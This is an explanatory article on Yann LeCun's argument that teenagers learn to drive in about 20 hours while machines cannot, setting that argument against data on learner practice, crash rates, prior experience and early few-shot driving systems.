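# Learning to drive and other physical tasks as a test of artificial general intelligence

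## The argument from the teenage driver

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across a wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about whether any system has reached it, partly because they disagree about which tasks count. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed driving as a test for years. He argues that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while machines have had vastly more practice and still cannot drive everywhere that people can. He concludes that machines must lack something that people have.

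The latest round of this argument took place on 22 November 2026. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked it out with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, responded that superintelligence had arrived. The word usually means AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. El Cronista (2026) reports that Musk posted this at 11:26 UTC in reply to the commentator Liv Boeree, without naming the model he had in mind or offering specific evidence.

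LeCun replied within hours, in a post that NDTV (2026) reproduces. He wrote that we "still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", though most 17-year-olds need only 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. He added that data could not be the obstacle, since "we have (you have) billions of hours" of it. The "you" is presumably Tesla, which collects recordings from its customers' cars. LeCun also said that no robot comes close to matching an untrained eight-year-old, and he preferred not to "talk about cats". He called the result "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Other users objected at once, and one argued that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

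LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, and there was soon little reason to. Alpöge had released the proof as some 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Experts still had to confirm that the code stated the right theorem and relied on no hidden assumptions, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out on the day of the announcement. On 21 November two Lean community organisations, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, certified both the statement and the proof. They had run the proof through several independent proof checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran his own check, in which all 175,187 files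 compiled and the proof rested only on the standard axioms (Tesla Mag, 2026).

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the certificate covered the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version. No journal had yet published a complete human-readable account, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked that no human yet fully understands the proof. The certificate makes the theorem look secure, but Claude's contribution, on which the talk of superintelligence depends, is harder to measure. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances beyond his own command of some of the mathematics.

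Like Musk, Alexandr Wang drew a large conclusion. Wang, who leads AI at Meta, LeCun's former employer, wrote on the same day that superintelligence was arriving. *La superintelligence est en train d'arriver* (Imperatrice, 2026) sets the two men's views side by side. In Tesla Mag's summary, Wang reasons that the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than AI research, so a model that can help to prove it will also be able to automate AI research and improve itself. A system could automate AI research without ever having steered a car, so LeCun's reply does not answer Wang's worry.

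The teenage-driver argument does bear on Musk's word. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) records that in August Musk forecast superhuman AI by the end of 2027 for anything digital "that doesn't require shaping atoms". That forecast excluded driving and housework. His November declaration, as El Cronista reports it, had no such limit, and LeCun challenged it on the physical tasks that the August forecast had left out.

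### What Level 5 means

Level 5 is the top of a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses for automated driving. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, but the person must still watch the road. A Level 3 system drives by itself under set conditions but can prompt the person to take over. A Level 4 system needs no person within its set conditions, which may be a particular city, type of road or kind of weather. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could.

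El Cronista describes Level 5 as driving in all conditions and situations, which is slightly too strong, since a blizzard that would stop any human driver may also stop a Level 5 car. Level 5 differs from Level 4 in the range of conditions the car can handle. A car that drove more safely than any person within one city would still be Level 4 if it could not drive elsewhere. The claim that no car has reached Level 5 is therefore weaker than the claim that machines cannot drive. Waymo already carries passengers with nobody at the controls in the areas it serves.

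### How the claim has changed since 2018

LeCun made this comparison long before the exchange with Musk, and its numbers have changed since. In O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. YANN LECUN*, from the 2018 interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, he said a human learns to drive with 15 hours of training "without crashing into anything". He said a car using the reinforcement learning of the time would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it figured out how to avoid them.

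The 20-hour figure appears in LeCun's *Learning From Observation*, published on 1 January 2020 in *The Batch*, a newsletter from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI. LeCun asked how it is that many people learn to drive "fairly safely" in that time when imitation learning takes hundreds of thousands of hours and reinforcement learning takes millions. "Clearly we're missing something big," he added. Imitation learning trains a system to copy the recorded actions of experts, here human drivers. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things out and adjusts to a reward signal. In *Self-Supervised Learning & World Models*, a talk for a robotics conference, LeCun (2020) instead gave a figure of 30 hours for learning to drive a car or land an airplane.

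From 2022 on, LeCun's figure for how long a teenager takes to learn to drive stays at about 20 hours. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Yann LeCun* (2022), dated 22 January, he contrasted the roughly 20 hours most teenagers need with the "millions of hours of simulated practice" after which a self-driving car still could not drive properly. A month later, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) compared the same 20 hours with millions or billions of pieces of labelled data plus millions of trials in virtual environments. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on LeCun's research programme, gives "twenty hours or so". The slides for LeCun's Harvard lecture of 28 March 2024, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), repeat the 20 hours but give no driving data for the machine. They state only that "unlimited Level-5 autonomous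 driving" does not exist, alongside the example of a 10-year-old who learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in minutes.

By February 2026, LeCun had left Meta and started his own company. That month he spoke at the India AI Impact Summit. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he called large language models (systems such as GPT or Claude, which learn mainly from text) a dead end on the way to AGI. His example in that speech was the cat, whose physical understanding and control no robot can match.

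The drift between 15, 20 and 30 hours makes little difference. The number stands for "very little", LeCun gave no source for it in either the 2020 essay or the 2026 post, and a factor of two hardly matters when the machine's figure runs to hundreds of thousands. The change in what the machine's figure measures matters more. In 2020 it was the number of hours a learning algorithm takes, but by 2026 it was the number of hours of recordings a company has, whether or not its engineers have trained anything on most of them. If his plurals are read as the smallest numbers they allow, the ratio of machine hours to human hours went from about 10,000 to 1 to about 100 million to 1, but this doesn't mean that machines became slower learners.

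The standard for success rose too. The 2020 essay describes people driving "fairly safely" and implies that machines can do the same after enough hours. In 2022 the criticism was that machines did not drive properly or reliably, and by 2024 it was that they were not capable of *unlimited* driving. Raising the standard is reasonable if the aim is to identify what machines cannot yet do. But it means that the teenager and the machine are no longer judged by the same test, because nobody asks a learner with 20 hours of practice to show that she can drive in every city and every kind of weather.

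### The argument step by step

LeCun has never published the argument as a formal one, but his statements supply most of it. Set out in full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.
2. Machines have had vastly more driving experience than that.
3. No machine can yet drive wherever and whenever a person can.
4. An AI with general intelligence at the human level could do what an ordinary teenager can do.
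5. If a learner gets vastly more practice than a person and still does worse, then its way of learning lacks something.
6. So no AI has reached AGI (from 1, 3 and 4).
7. So current machine learning lacks a method that people have (from 1, 2, 3 and 5).

The argument combines two complaints, that machines do not yet drive as well as people and that they need far too much practice to learn. LeCun usually makes them together, but one could be resolved without the other. If an engineer built a car that could drive anywhere on Earth after training on a billion hours of recordings, that would resolve the complaint about performance but not the one about learning. A car that learned to follow one quiet lane in an afternoon, starting from nothing, would have learned quickly in a sense, but it would still drive much worse than a person.

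The two conclusions are likewise independent. Any support for the claim that AGI has not been reached comes from what machines cannot do, not from the hours of data they need. The claim that a learning method is missing rests on those hours, and someone could accept it while believing that AGI has already been reached by a method that uses data inefficiently. Someone could also believe that AGI has not been reached but that existing methods are enough to reach it with a few more years of engineering.

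The step to "no AGI" depends heavily on premise 4, which LeCun's definition of AGI supports. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that people really mean human-level AI when they say AGI, and he takes that to include systems with all the capabilities of humans. Under that definition, a system that lacks one everyday skill is not AGI. Looser definitions allow for a missing skill, and they differ on whether physical skill counts at all. NDTV notes that neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed threshold, and a definition of superintelligence that says "nearly all fields" leaves room for an exception or two.

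The argument also compares different kinds of system. The systems that fail to reach Level 5 are specialised for driving, while the one that helped with the Riemann hypothesis is a language model that Anthropic did not build to drive. When LeCun uses the driving systems' failures to dispute claims about the language model, he assumes that if specialised systems cannot drive everywhere, a general-purpose one cannot either. That assumption is plausible, but testing it would require having the general-purpose model itself drive.

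Under premise 1, a teenager who has driven for 20 hours has learned to drive, even if she has never seen snow. Under premise 3, the machine must handle every road a person can manage. LeCun appeals to common sense to reconcile the two. Meta AI's post describes just this driver, who should know that snow is slippery and can send a car into a skid, and who can therefore cope with a road she has never practised on. If that is right, 20 hours of practice prepare her for more roads than she has driven on. But this is a claim about how new drivers behave, and accident records could count against it.

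### Why machines need so much practice

The complaint about learning concerns sample efficiency, which is how well a learner performs for a given amount of experience. *Vision-Based Autonomous Driving* (2020) compares three ways of training a program to do one driving task in a simulator. Pure reinforcement learning needed 288 hours of driving data, imitation learning needed 14 hours, and the researchers' own method needed 5 hours. Their method first learned a model of how the simulated road responds, then used that model to choose actions. They add that the method is only as good as the learned model, and that a perfect model of a real, complex environment remains hard to learn.

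LeCun attributes such gaps to how much information a machine gets from each trial. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that in reinforcement learning, the machine only occasionally gets feedback, in the form of a single number for how well or badly it did. A picture labelled with one of 1,000 categories provides a little less than 10 bits. A machine that has to predict the next stretch of a video gets feedback from everything that then happens on screen. This last method is called self-supervised learning, because the data themselves provide the correct answers.

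Language models already learn this way from text. Engineers first train them to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge and varied collection of text (pretraining), then adjust them on a smaller set of examples for a particular job (fine-tuning). Pretraining is the closest thing a machine has to the years a teenager lives before her first driving lesson. LeCun argues that text is the wrong preparation for driving, and in 2022 he said that nobody had really succeeded in doing this kind of pretraining with video.

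LeCun proposes that the missing method is a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of one's own actions. He often returns to the example of driving beside a cliff. A person knows from everyday physics that turning the wheel towards the edge will send the car over. A reinforcement learner without a world model has to fall thousands of times to find out that falling is bad, then thousands more to learn how to avoid it. LeCun told Fridman that many people respond by pointing to the background knowledge a human learner brings to the task. He agrees, and he thinks people acquire that knowledge mostly by watching, in the first months of life.

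So he turns the most common objection into support for his second conclusion. His argument shows that something in a person's life before the first lesson makes the lessons go quickly, and the simulator result fits the idea that a learned model reduces the practice needed. But the argument does not show that watching the world is the cause. Evolution may have built in much of what a driver needs, or existing methods may succeed with enough of the right video. Meta AI's post is more careful than the slogan and presents the link between observation and common sense as a hypothesis.

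Other researchers accept part of LeCun's complaint without adopting his remedy. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that today's systems still lack the ability to learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). His colleague Demis Hassabis considers AGI possible within five years, according to the same article. LeCun says there that intelligence shows when one solves new problems without any prior training. This is a stricter test than the teenager's, which allows 20 hours of practice.

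### Moravec's paradox

A machine that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot load a dishwasher would be an extreme case of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. LeCun summarizes the paradox in his Harvard slides by saying that what is easy for humans is difficult for AI, and vice versa. The usual explanation is that natural selection worked on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract reasoning for far less time. As a result, people see and move without effort but find algebra hard, and they misjudge how much computation each takes.

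The paradox weakens both Musk's argument and LeCun's. Musk inferred from a feat at the limit of human mathematics that superintelligence had arrived. That inference holds only if a machine that can do what people find hardest can also do what they find easy. But if human ease is a poor guide to a task's difficulty, driving is not simple just because "most 17 year olds can learn" it, and a machine's failure at it is weaker evidence against its intelligence than it seems. LeCun partly acknowledged this when he told Manyika that human intelligence is "very specialized", shaped by what our species needed to survive. If so, the lack of a human speciality such as driving does not by itself show that a machine lacks generality.

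### Five measures for comparing drivers

The program's 14 hours of imitation learning in the simulator are fewer than LeCun's teenager gets, but no one would say it had beaten her, because it had learned only one task on a simulated road. Hours of practice mean little without knowing what the learner started with and what it could do at the end. Five measures cover most of what a fair comparison needs, and LeCun's statements cover some of them more fully than others.

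| Measure | What it records | What LeCun's comparison supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Prior experience | Everything the learner brings to the task: evolved structure and earlier life for a person, pretraining for a machine | Nothing in the 2026 post; in 2022 he agreed that it explains the teenager's speed |
| Task-specific practice | Experience gained in doing the task itself, such as hours at the wheel | 20 hours for the teenager; for the machine, anything from hundreds of thousands of hours to billions |
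| Conditions handled | The places, roads, traffic and weather in which the learner can drive | Level 5 for the machine, unspecified for the teenager |
| Reliability | How often the learner crashes or needs rescue | "Fairly safely" for people in 2020; no rate for either side |
| Breadth of other skills | What else the same learner can do | Implied: the teenager also clears tables and the driving system only drives |

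The complaint about learning depends on the first two rows together, and the complaint about performance depends on the next two. The last row determines how much a success would prove. A system that drives flawlessly everywhere but can do nothing else would not be AGI, though it would refute the claim that machines cannot reach Level 5.

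## How much practice and prior experience a new driver has

Most official figures for a learner's practice are two or three times LeCun's 20 hours. All US states but Arkansas and Mississippi require practice with an experienced driver in the car, according to the policy report *Summary of State Laws Addressing the Supervised Driving Requirement*, though five of them accept an alternative such as a driving course or waive the hours in some cases. The most common requirement for a teenager is 50 hours. Maine requires 70, while Iowa requires 20 before an intermediate licence and 10 more before a full one. Lessons with a professional instructor are separate. Forty-five states require some night practice, but only four mention bad weather.

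Britain sets no minimum amount of practice. The insurer Collingwood, in *How Many Hours of Practice Do You Really Need*, cites a Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) figure that learners need an average of 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice, 67 hours in all, before they are ready. DVSA, which runs the British driving test, sets no target in its current advice to learners, *Learning to drive and practising*, and tells them only that the more they drive before the test, the safer they are likely to be after it.

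The practice hours a parent has to certify may differ from the hours a teenager actually drives. Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues (2020) measured actual driving in *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers’ Crash Risk During the First Year*. Between 2011 and 2014, they fitted cameras, motion sensors and GPS to the cars of 90 teenagers in southwestern Virginia, within three weeks of each getting a learner's permit. On average, the teenagers practised for 48 hours (Virginia requires 45) and covered 1,259 miles, spread over 89 days. The totals varied so much (the standard deviation was 33 hours) that some of the teenagers probably drove no more than LeCun's 20 hours, at least in the cars with cameras.

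So 20 hours is low for a typical teenager but not absurd. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016), a review of the field, cites one of the few studies of how long learners take, which found that they pick up steering, braking, lane keeping and reversing in about 6 hours. Some states also require very little practice from adults. Maryland, for example, requires only 14 hours from learners aged 25 or over. The exact number of hours matters less than what the driver can do after practising.

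### What a pass certifies

*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) describes Ohio's two-part road test. The applicant steers the car around a set of markers, then drives on the road while an examiner checks turns, starts and stops, reversing, signals, choice of lane and distance from other cars. None of these tasks requires driving in snow, fog or an unfamiliar city. Of 136,643 people under 25 who took the test for the first time in 2018, 30% failed one part or the other.

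Britain's driving agency, DVSA, has recently made a clearer distinction between passing the test and driving well. Its *Driving skills* (2026) explains that it rewrote the list of 27 skills on its website for learners because instructors had complained that the site focused too much on the test. The agency changed the heading from skills needed to pass to skills needed "to drive safely". American researchers make the same distinction. In *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2024) found that 28 states required both professional lessons and supervised practice in 2022, but they still warned doctors in every state that a teenage patient with a licence may be "ill prepared for safe driving".

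Most American teenagers first get an intermediate licence, which limits night driving and the number of young passengers. In that respect, a new driver is more like a Level 4 car than the Level 5 car LeCun asks for.

### How well new drivers drive

In 2022, drivers aged 16 to 19 had 7.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 5.1 for drivers in their twenties and 1.9 for those aged 30 to 59, according to *Fatality Facts 2024 Teenagers* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Weast's *Teenagers*, also from IIHS, reports that teenagers' rate of police-reported crashes is more than four times that of drivers aged 20 and over. Even so, teenagers have only one fatal crash in about 13 million miles. LeCun's phrase "fairly safely" is reasonable if new drivers are compared with a reinforcement learner that drives off cliffs,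 but too generous if they are compared with drivers their parents' age.

Those averages mix 16-year-olds in their first week with 19-year-olds in their fourth year, so they hide the worst period. The Virginia cameras show it better. Of the 90 teenagers, 82 stayed in the study through their first year of driving alone, averaging 4,638 miles each. In that year, 28 of them had 49 crashes that damaged property or were serious enough to report to the police. Across all 82, that is roughly one crash per 7,800 miles. The cameras recorded damage that would not appear in any police file, so this rate can't be compared with official crash rates, including Waymo's.

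*Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license*, from the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), describes another analysis of these 90 teenagers. The researchers also filmed 131 parents driving the same cars on similar roads, and counted near misses along with crashes. The teenagers' rate of crashes and near misses was about eight times higher in their first three months with a licence than in their last three months on a permit. As learners, they had been about as safe as the adults.

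New drivers are as skilled the day after they pass the test as the day before, but they no longer have a parent in the car. Simons-Morton and Ehsani call the help that supervising parents give "co-driving". Parents tell the learner to slow down before a turn, point out the crosswalk behind a parked van and forbid the phone. With that help, a learner with 50 hours of practice can drive about as safely as an adult, but she is much less safe without it. Her supervised record is therefore closer to that of a Level 2 system, with a person watching the road, than to that of a driverless car. Part of the jump in risk also came from how the teenagers chose to drive, since hard braking, sharp turns and rapid acceleration became four times as frequent once they drove alone.

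New drivers mostly lack skill in anticipating hazards and managing attention, rather than in controlling the car. More than 45% of their crashes come from a failure to anticipate or respond to a hazard, according to *HazAPP*, the plan for a trial that will teach parents to train this skill. Attention also develops slowly. In test-track experiments that Simons-Morton and Ehsani review, researchers gave drivers a phone task as they approached a traffic light. New drivers ran the red light more often than experienced adults did, and they had not improved after a year and about 3,000 miles of driving alone.

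LeCun's favourite example is a driver who has never met snow but knows that it is slippery. The camera footage offers some support for it. The Virginia teenagers drove less riskily at night and on wet roads than by day and on dry ones, which suggests that they recognised the danger and slowed down. But being careful on a slippery road is easier than handling a skid. Weast reports that skid-control courses seem to *raise* crash risk, particularly among young men, perhaps because they come away overconfident. A new driver with common sense may get through her first snowfall mainly by going slowly or staying at home.

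### How long the improvement takes

Simons-Morton and Ehsani conclude that new drivers improve fastest in their first six months and first 1,000 miles alone, and then more slowly over years. At the Virginia teenagers' average speed of about 27 miles an hour, 1,000 miles takes about 37 hours. Together with the 48 hours of supervised practice, the period of fastest learning lasts about 85 hours at the wheel. *HazAPP* reports a 40% fall in teenagers' crashes after 18 months of driving.

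Ohio's records also show an early drop in crash rates. New drivers under 25 had about 30 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first two months and 143 in their first year, or nearly 15 a month in the first two months and about 11 a month over the next ten. These rates are per driver, so the fall per mile would be steeper if people drive more as they gain confidence.

The camera studies are harder to interpret. NICHD found no fall in the rate of crashes and near misses over the first year. In an earlier study, Simons-Morton, Klauer and colleagues followed 42 new drivers for 18 months and did find a decline, but the teenagers' overall rate was more than four times that of adults. One reason for the mixed results may be that the average describes few of the teenagers. Simons-Morton and Ehsani report that the 42 split into three groups of about equal size. The first group had few or no crashes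 and near misses from the start. The second had many for six months and then became about as safe as the first. The third had many throughout and did not improve. With so few drivers, a slightly different mix of the three groups would be enough to make the decline disappear.

Researchers also disagree about whether more practice before the test would reduce crashes. A Swedish study that Ehsani and colleagues cite compared teenagers who had practised for 120 hours on average with others who had practised for about 50. The first group had 46% fewer crashes, but the hours were self-reported, and careful families may practise more. Ehsani and colleagues list regular practice, but not total hours, among the factors that predicted crashes in the Virginia study. Weast finds that American driver education makes little or no difference to crashes. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver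 training* is the protocol for a better test, a randomised trial in which researchers plan to assign 999 learners in Pennsylvania to professional lessons, online hazard training or an unrelated course, and then follow them on the road.

In a study in Virginia, teenagers who made more handling errors in their first 10 hours of practice later crashed less. Six or seven additional errors in the sampled video were associated with less than half the risk of a first crash. Ehsani and colleagues suggest that the teenagers learned from these errors. If so, people learn to drive partly by trial and error, as a reinforcement learner does, but their errors are small, and a parent is usually close by to keep them small.

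### Youth and inexperience

Some of new drivers' crashes come from inexperience and others from youth, but the two causes are hard to separate because most beginners are young. *Risk Factors for Teen Drivers*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that 16-year-olds crash about 1.5 times as often per mile as 18- and 19-year-olds, but most of the older group have also been driving longer.

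Ohio's records partly get around this problem because they show when each person got a licence. Drivers licensed at 16 had 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first year, compared with 180 for those licensed at 18 and 131 for those licensed at 21 to 24. If youth were the main cause, the 16-year-olds should have had the highest rate. Unlike the older groups, they had to take 8 hours of professional lessons, practise for 50 hours and hold a permit for six months, because Ohio requires this only of applicants under 18. But Ohio also restricts when the youngest may drive, and nobody knows how many miles each group drove. After Walshe and colleagues adjusted for local income, time on a permit and performance in the test, the 16-year-olds still had a crash rate 19% lower than that of the 18-year-olds.

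Simons-Morton and Ehsani rank inexperience first and youth second, but give no percentage for either. They write that beginners of every age drive worst at the start, but that the youngest start with higher crash rates and improve more slowly. Temperament also plays a part. In Virginia, teenagers who scored high on sensation-seeking crashed sooner, and in simulator experiments young men took more risks with a risk-loving passenger their own age. For *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) interviewed new drivers repeatedly. The drivers described changes in skill, in thrill-seeking and in how much the status of being a driver mattered.

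A driver's crash rate depends on the risks she chooses to take as well as on her skill. A driving system doesn't take risks to impress its passengers, as a teenager might, so if it crashes as often as a 17-year-old, it has probably learned less about driving than she has.

### A hundred thousand waking hours

The teenager's 20 hours come at the end of a long life by the standards of machine training. Seventeen years at 16 waking hours a day is

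17 × 365 × 16 = 99,280 hours,

or about 100,000. Twenty hours is 0.02% of that, and even the British average of 67 hours is less than 0.07%. The sum is slightly too high, because small children sleep more. LeCun himself allows 16,000 waking hours for the first four years, or 11 a day, which would bring the total down to about 92,000.

He uses the figure of 16,000 hours in an estimate of how much a child has seen by the age of four, which he put forward in early 2024. He assumed that the two optic nerves together have 2 million fibres and that each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second:

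16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

By LeCun's count, the text used to train a large language model at the time came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child had taken in about 50 times as much. The rate per fibre is the weakest of these assumptions. In later talks he lowered it to one byte a second, which cuts the child's total to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly equal to the training text of the larger language models of that time. The estimate also counts the data that reaches the brain, which may be very different from what the brain uses. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. LeCun answers that this repetition is useful, because a learner that predicts its own input needs that input to have some regularity.

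LeCun makes this calculation to argue that text alone gives a machine too little to learn from, but it is hard to square with his other number. If a child has taken in between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ bytes by the age of four, a 17-year-old who needs little driving data to learn to drive has already taken in a great deal of other data.

The objection that she has had 17 years of training counts her whole life, which greatly reduces the ratio of machine to human hours. By this crude measure, the remaining gap depends on which of LeCun's figures for the machine one uses. His 2020 figure for imitation learning, read as 200,000 hours, is only twice her waking life, so the objection nearly closes the gap in the older version of the argument. His 2026 figure for recordings, read as two billion hours, is still 20,000 times her waking life.

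Counting hours of experience is a crude way to compare a machine with a new driver because the hours differ in kind. The machine spent all of its hours on driving, while the new driver spent hers on crawling, ball games, arguments, school and perhaps a few thousand hours in the passenger seat. Nobody knows which of these she draws on at the wheel. She was also acting during most of them, so she learned what happens when she pushes, throws or runs into things. A recording of someone else's drive doesn't let the machine try actions and see their results.

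### Does a long childhood answer the argument?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that prior experience largely explains why a teenager can learn to drive with so little practice. It compares her childhood to pretraining and her driving lessons to a short round of fine-tuning. The post uses a diagram by Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, to illustrate the opposing view that the brain must have a far better algorithm than deep learning.

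In his reply, Byrnes agrees that the raw comparison is "apples-and-oranges" but says his point was that AGI, as he uses the term, does not exist yet. To show why driving is still relevant, he proposes a fairer comparison, in which any known general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching YouTube and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes is confident that no existing algorithm would then drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have done it already, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. He concludes that the brain can do things that no existing algorithm can, even with the same data.

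The post's author agrees that AGI has not arrived and that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, particularly about how to train a world model whose knowledge carries over to new tasks. He does not expect those ideas to look exotic. He also rejects the claim that the childhood route would be easier, partly because the resulting model might be too big for a car's computer. He guesses there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a reinforcement learning method that plans with a learned model, could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied real driving. Nobody has built this larger version, and it would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, which is less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life but hundreds of times her practice.

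Byrnes's version is the better argument because it removes the unfairness that the slogan depends on. Premise 5 of LeCun's argument requires the machine to have had vastly more practice, while Byrnes's requires only that it do worse with equal experience. However, his evidence that it does worse is that no one has announced a success, and a company that has to put a safe product on the road has little reason to train a model on a childhood's worth of experience first. Nobody has run his full comparison, but engineers have tried parts of it by pretraining driving models on video, and those trials are better evidence than the lack of an announcement. His standard is also a little too high. He asks for a "human-level self-driving car" after 30 hours, but a fair test would ask the machine only to match the person he has in mind, who at 30 hours is a learner who still needs a parent beside her.

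### What evolution contributes

Neither side of that exchange counts the experience of the teenager's ancestors. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the case for counting it in 2019, in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*. He argues that animals don't acquire most of their behavior the way artificial networks learn. A foal walks within hours of birth and a spider hunts without lessons, before either could have worked through millions of examples. Evolution shaped their genomes over many generations, and the genome sets up a brain ready to behave sensibly or to learn certain things very quickly.

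Zador points out that the human genome holds at most about a gigabyte, while a full list of the brain's connections would take up vastly more. Genes therefore cannot specify each connection individually and must encode compact rules for growing the wiring. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it favours general, reusable circuits over memorised details.

If Zador is right, the usual comparison is unfair to the machine, because it counts only the teenager's driving lessons, while the machine's training also does the work of childhood and some of the work of evolution. A company also needs to train the system only once and can then copy the result into every car it makes. But cars are too recent for humans to have evolved to drive them. Evolution can have supplied only more general abilities, such as a sense of depth and motion, quick control of the hands and feet, and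 a feel for what other people are about to do. Zador's argument doesn't show how much of driving consists of these abilities, or how an engineer could build them in without repeating evolution's search.

LeCun puts more weight on watching the world in infancy than on evolved structure. It is difficult to tell from a teenager's driving which matters more, because she has both human genes and a childhood of observation. More and better video should help a machine if observation matters more, but if evolved structure does, it may help less than hoped until someone finds the right structure to learn with.

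Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, discussed LeCun's example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He remembered the figure as 10 hours and accepted it. He thought evolution might explain much of why people learn to drive so quickly, just as it is usually said to explain Moravec's paradox. He recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, even though children of that age spend most of their time at home and see little variety. This memory is weak evidence, but the point about variety is a fair challenge to LeCun's byte count, because a child may not learn much about roads from a large amount of data from the same living room.

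Sutskever did not think that evolution could be the whole explanation, because people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and their ancestors needed neither. He took this as a sign that people have better machinery for learning. Part of it may be an internal sense of how well they are doing, which he compared to the value function in reinforcement learning, an estimate of how well things are going before the final outcome is known. For example, a teenager learning to drive can tell immediately that she is driving badly, without having to crash first.

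This would explain how she learns from so few disasters, and it fits the Virginia finding about early errors. However, the crash record suggests that the inner judge is not very accurate. Weast reports that young drivers tend to overestimate their ability and underestimate the dangers on the road, and Simons-Morton and Ehsani point out that drivers often make mistakes without getting any feedback. A driver may sense that a turn was jerky, for example, but not that she failed to see a cyclist. Sutskever did not explain how the human method works, saying he had ideas about it that he could not discuss freely.

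### The new driver on the five measures

| Measure | The new driver |
|---|---|
| Prior experience | Evolved structure that nobody can count in hours; about 92,000 to 100,000 waking hours by the age of 17; 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes of visual input by the age of four, on LeCun's estimates |
| Task-specific practice | 48 hours on average in the study by Ehsani and colleagues; 50 hours under the most common US rule; about 67 hours before the British test. The steepest improvement continues for roughly the first 1,000 miles alone |
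| Conditions handled | Ordinary roads by day and, in most US states, some practice at night; snow and other bad weather mostly untested; limits on night driving and young passengers at first |
| Reliability | With a parent in the car, close to an adult's. Alone, about one crash per 7,800 miles in the first year, minor damage included; 7.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles at ages 16 to 19, against 1.9 at ages 30 to 59 |
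| Breadth of other skills | Everything else an ordinary 17-year-old can do, from holding a conversation to clearing a table, and the ability to learn most other jobs |

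## Machines that learned to drive from minutes or hours of practice

Several research teams have taught machines part of driving with very little practice, in some cases far less than a teenager gets. One car learned to follow a lane in 15 minutes. These results contradict LeCun's 2020 estimates of how much practice a machine needs if "driving" can mean keeping one car on one road, though the word usually means much more.

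### Copying a human driver

The oldest of these systems, which Dean Pomerleau designed and described in *ALVINN* (1989), steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. A small neural network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and readings from a laser range finder, and output a steering direction. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, each paired with the correct direction. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace. A conventional vision program drove the same path twice as fast, but its programmers had spent many months on it, while the network trained in half an hour.

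Pomerleau soon gave up the artificial pictures, which took hours to generate and did not look enough like real roads. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1991) had the network learn from a person driving the van at about 4 miles an hour. After five minutes of training, the network could steer at 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, even on parts of the road that were not in its training. It drove for up to half a mile at a time, until the road ended or the van reached a difficult intersection. Pomerleau trained a separate network for each kind of road, such as a dirt track, a bicycle path or a two-lane highway.

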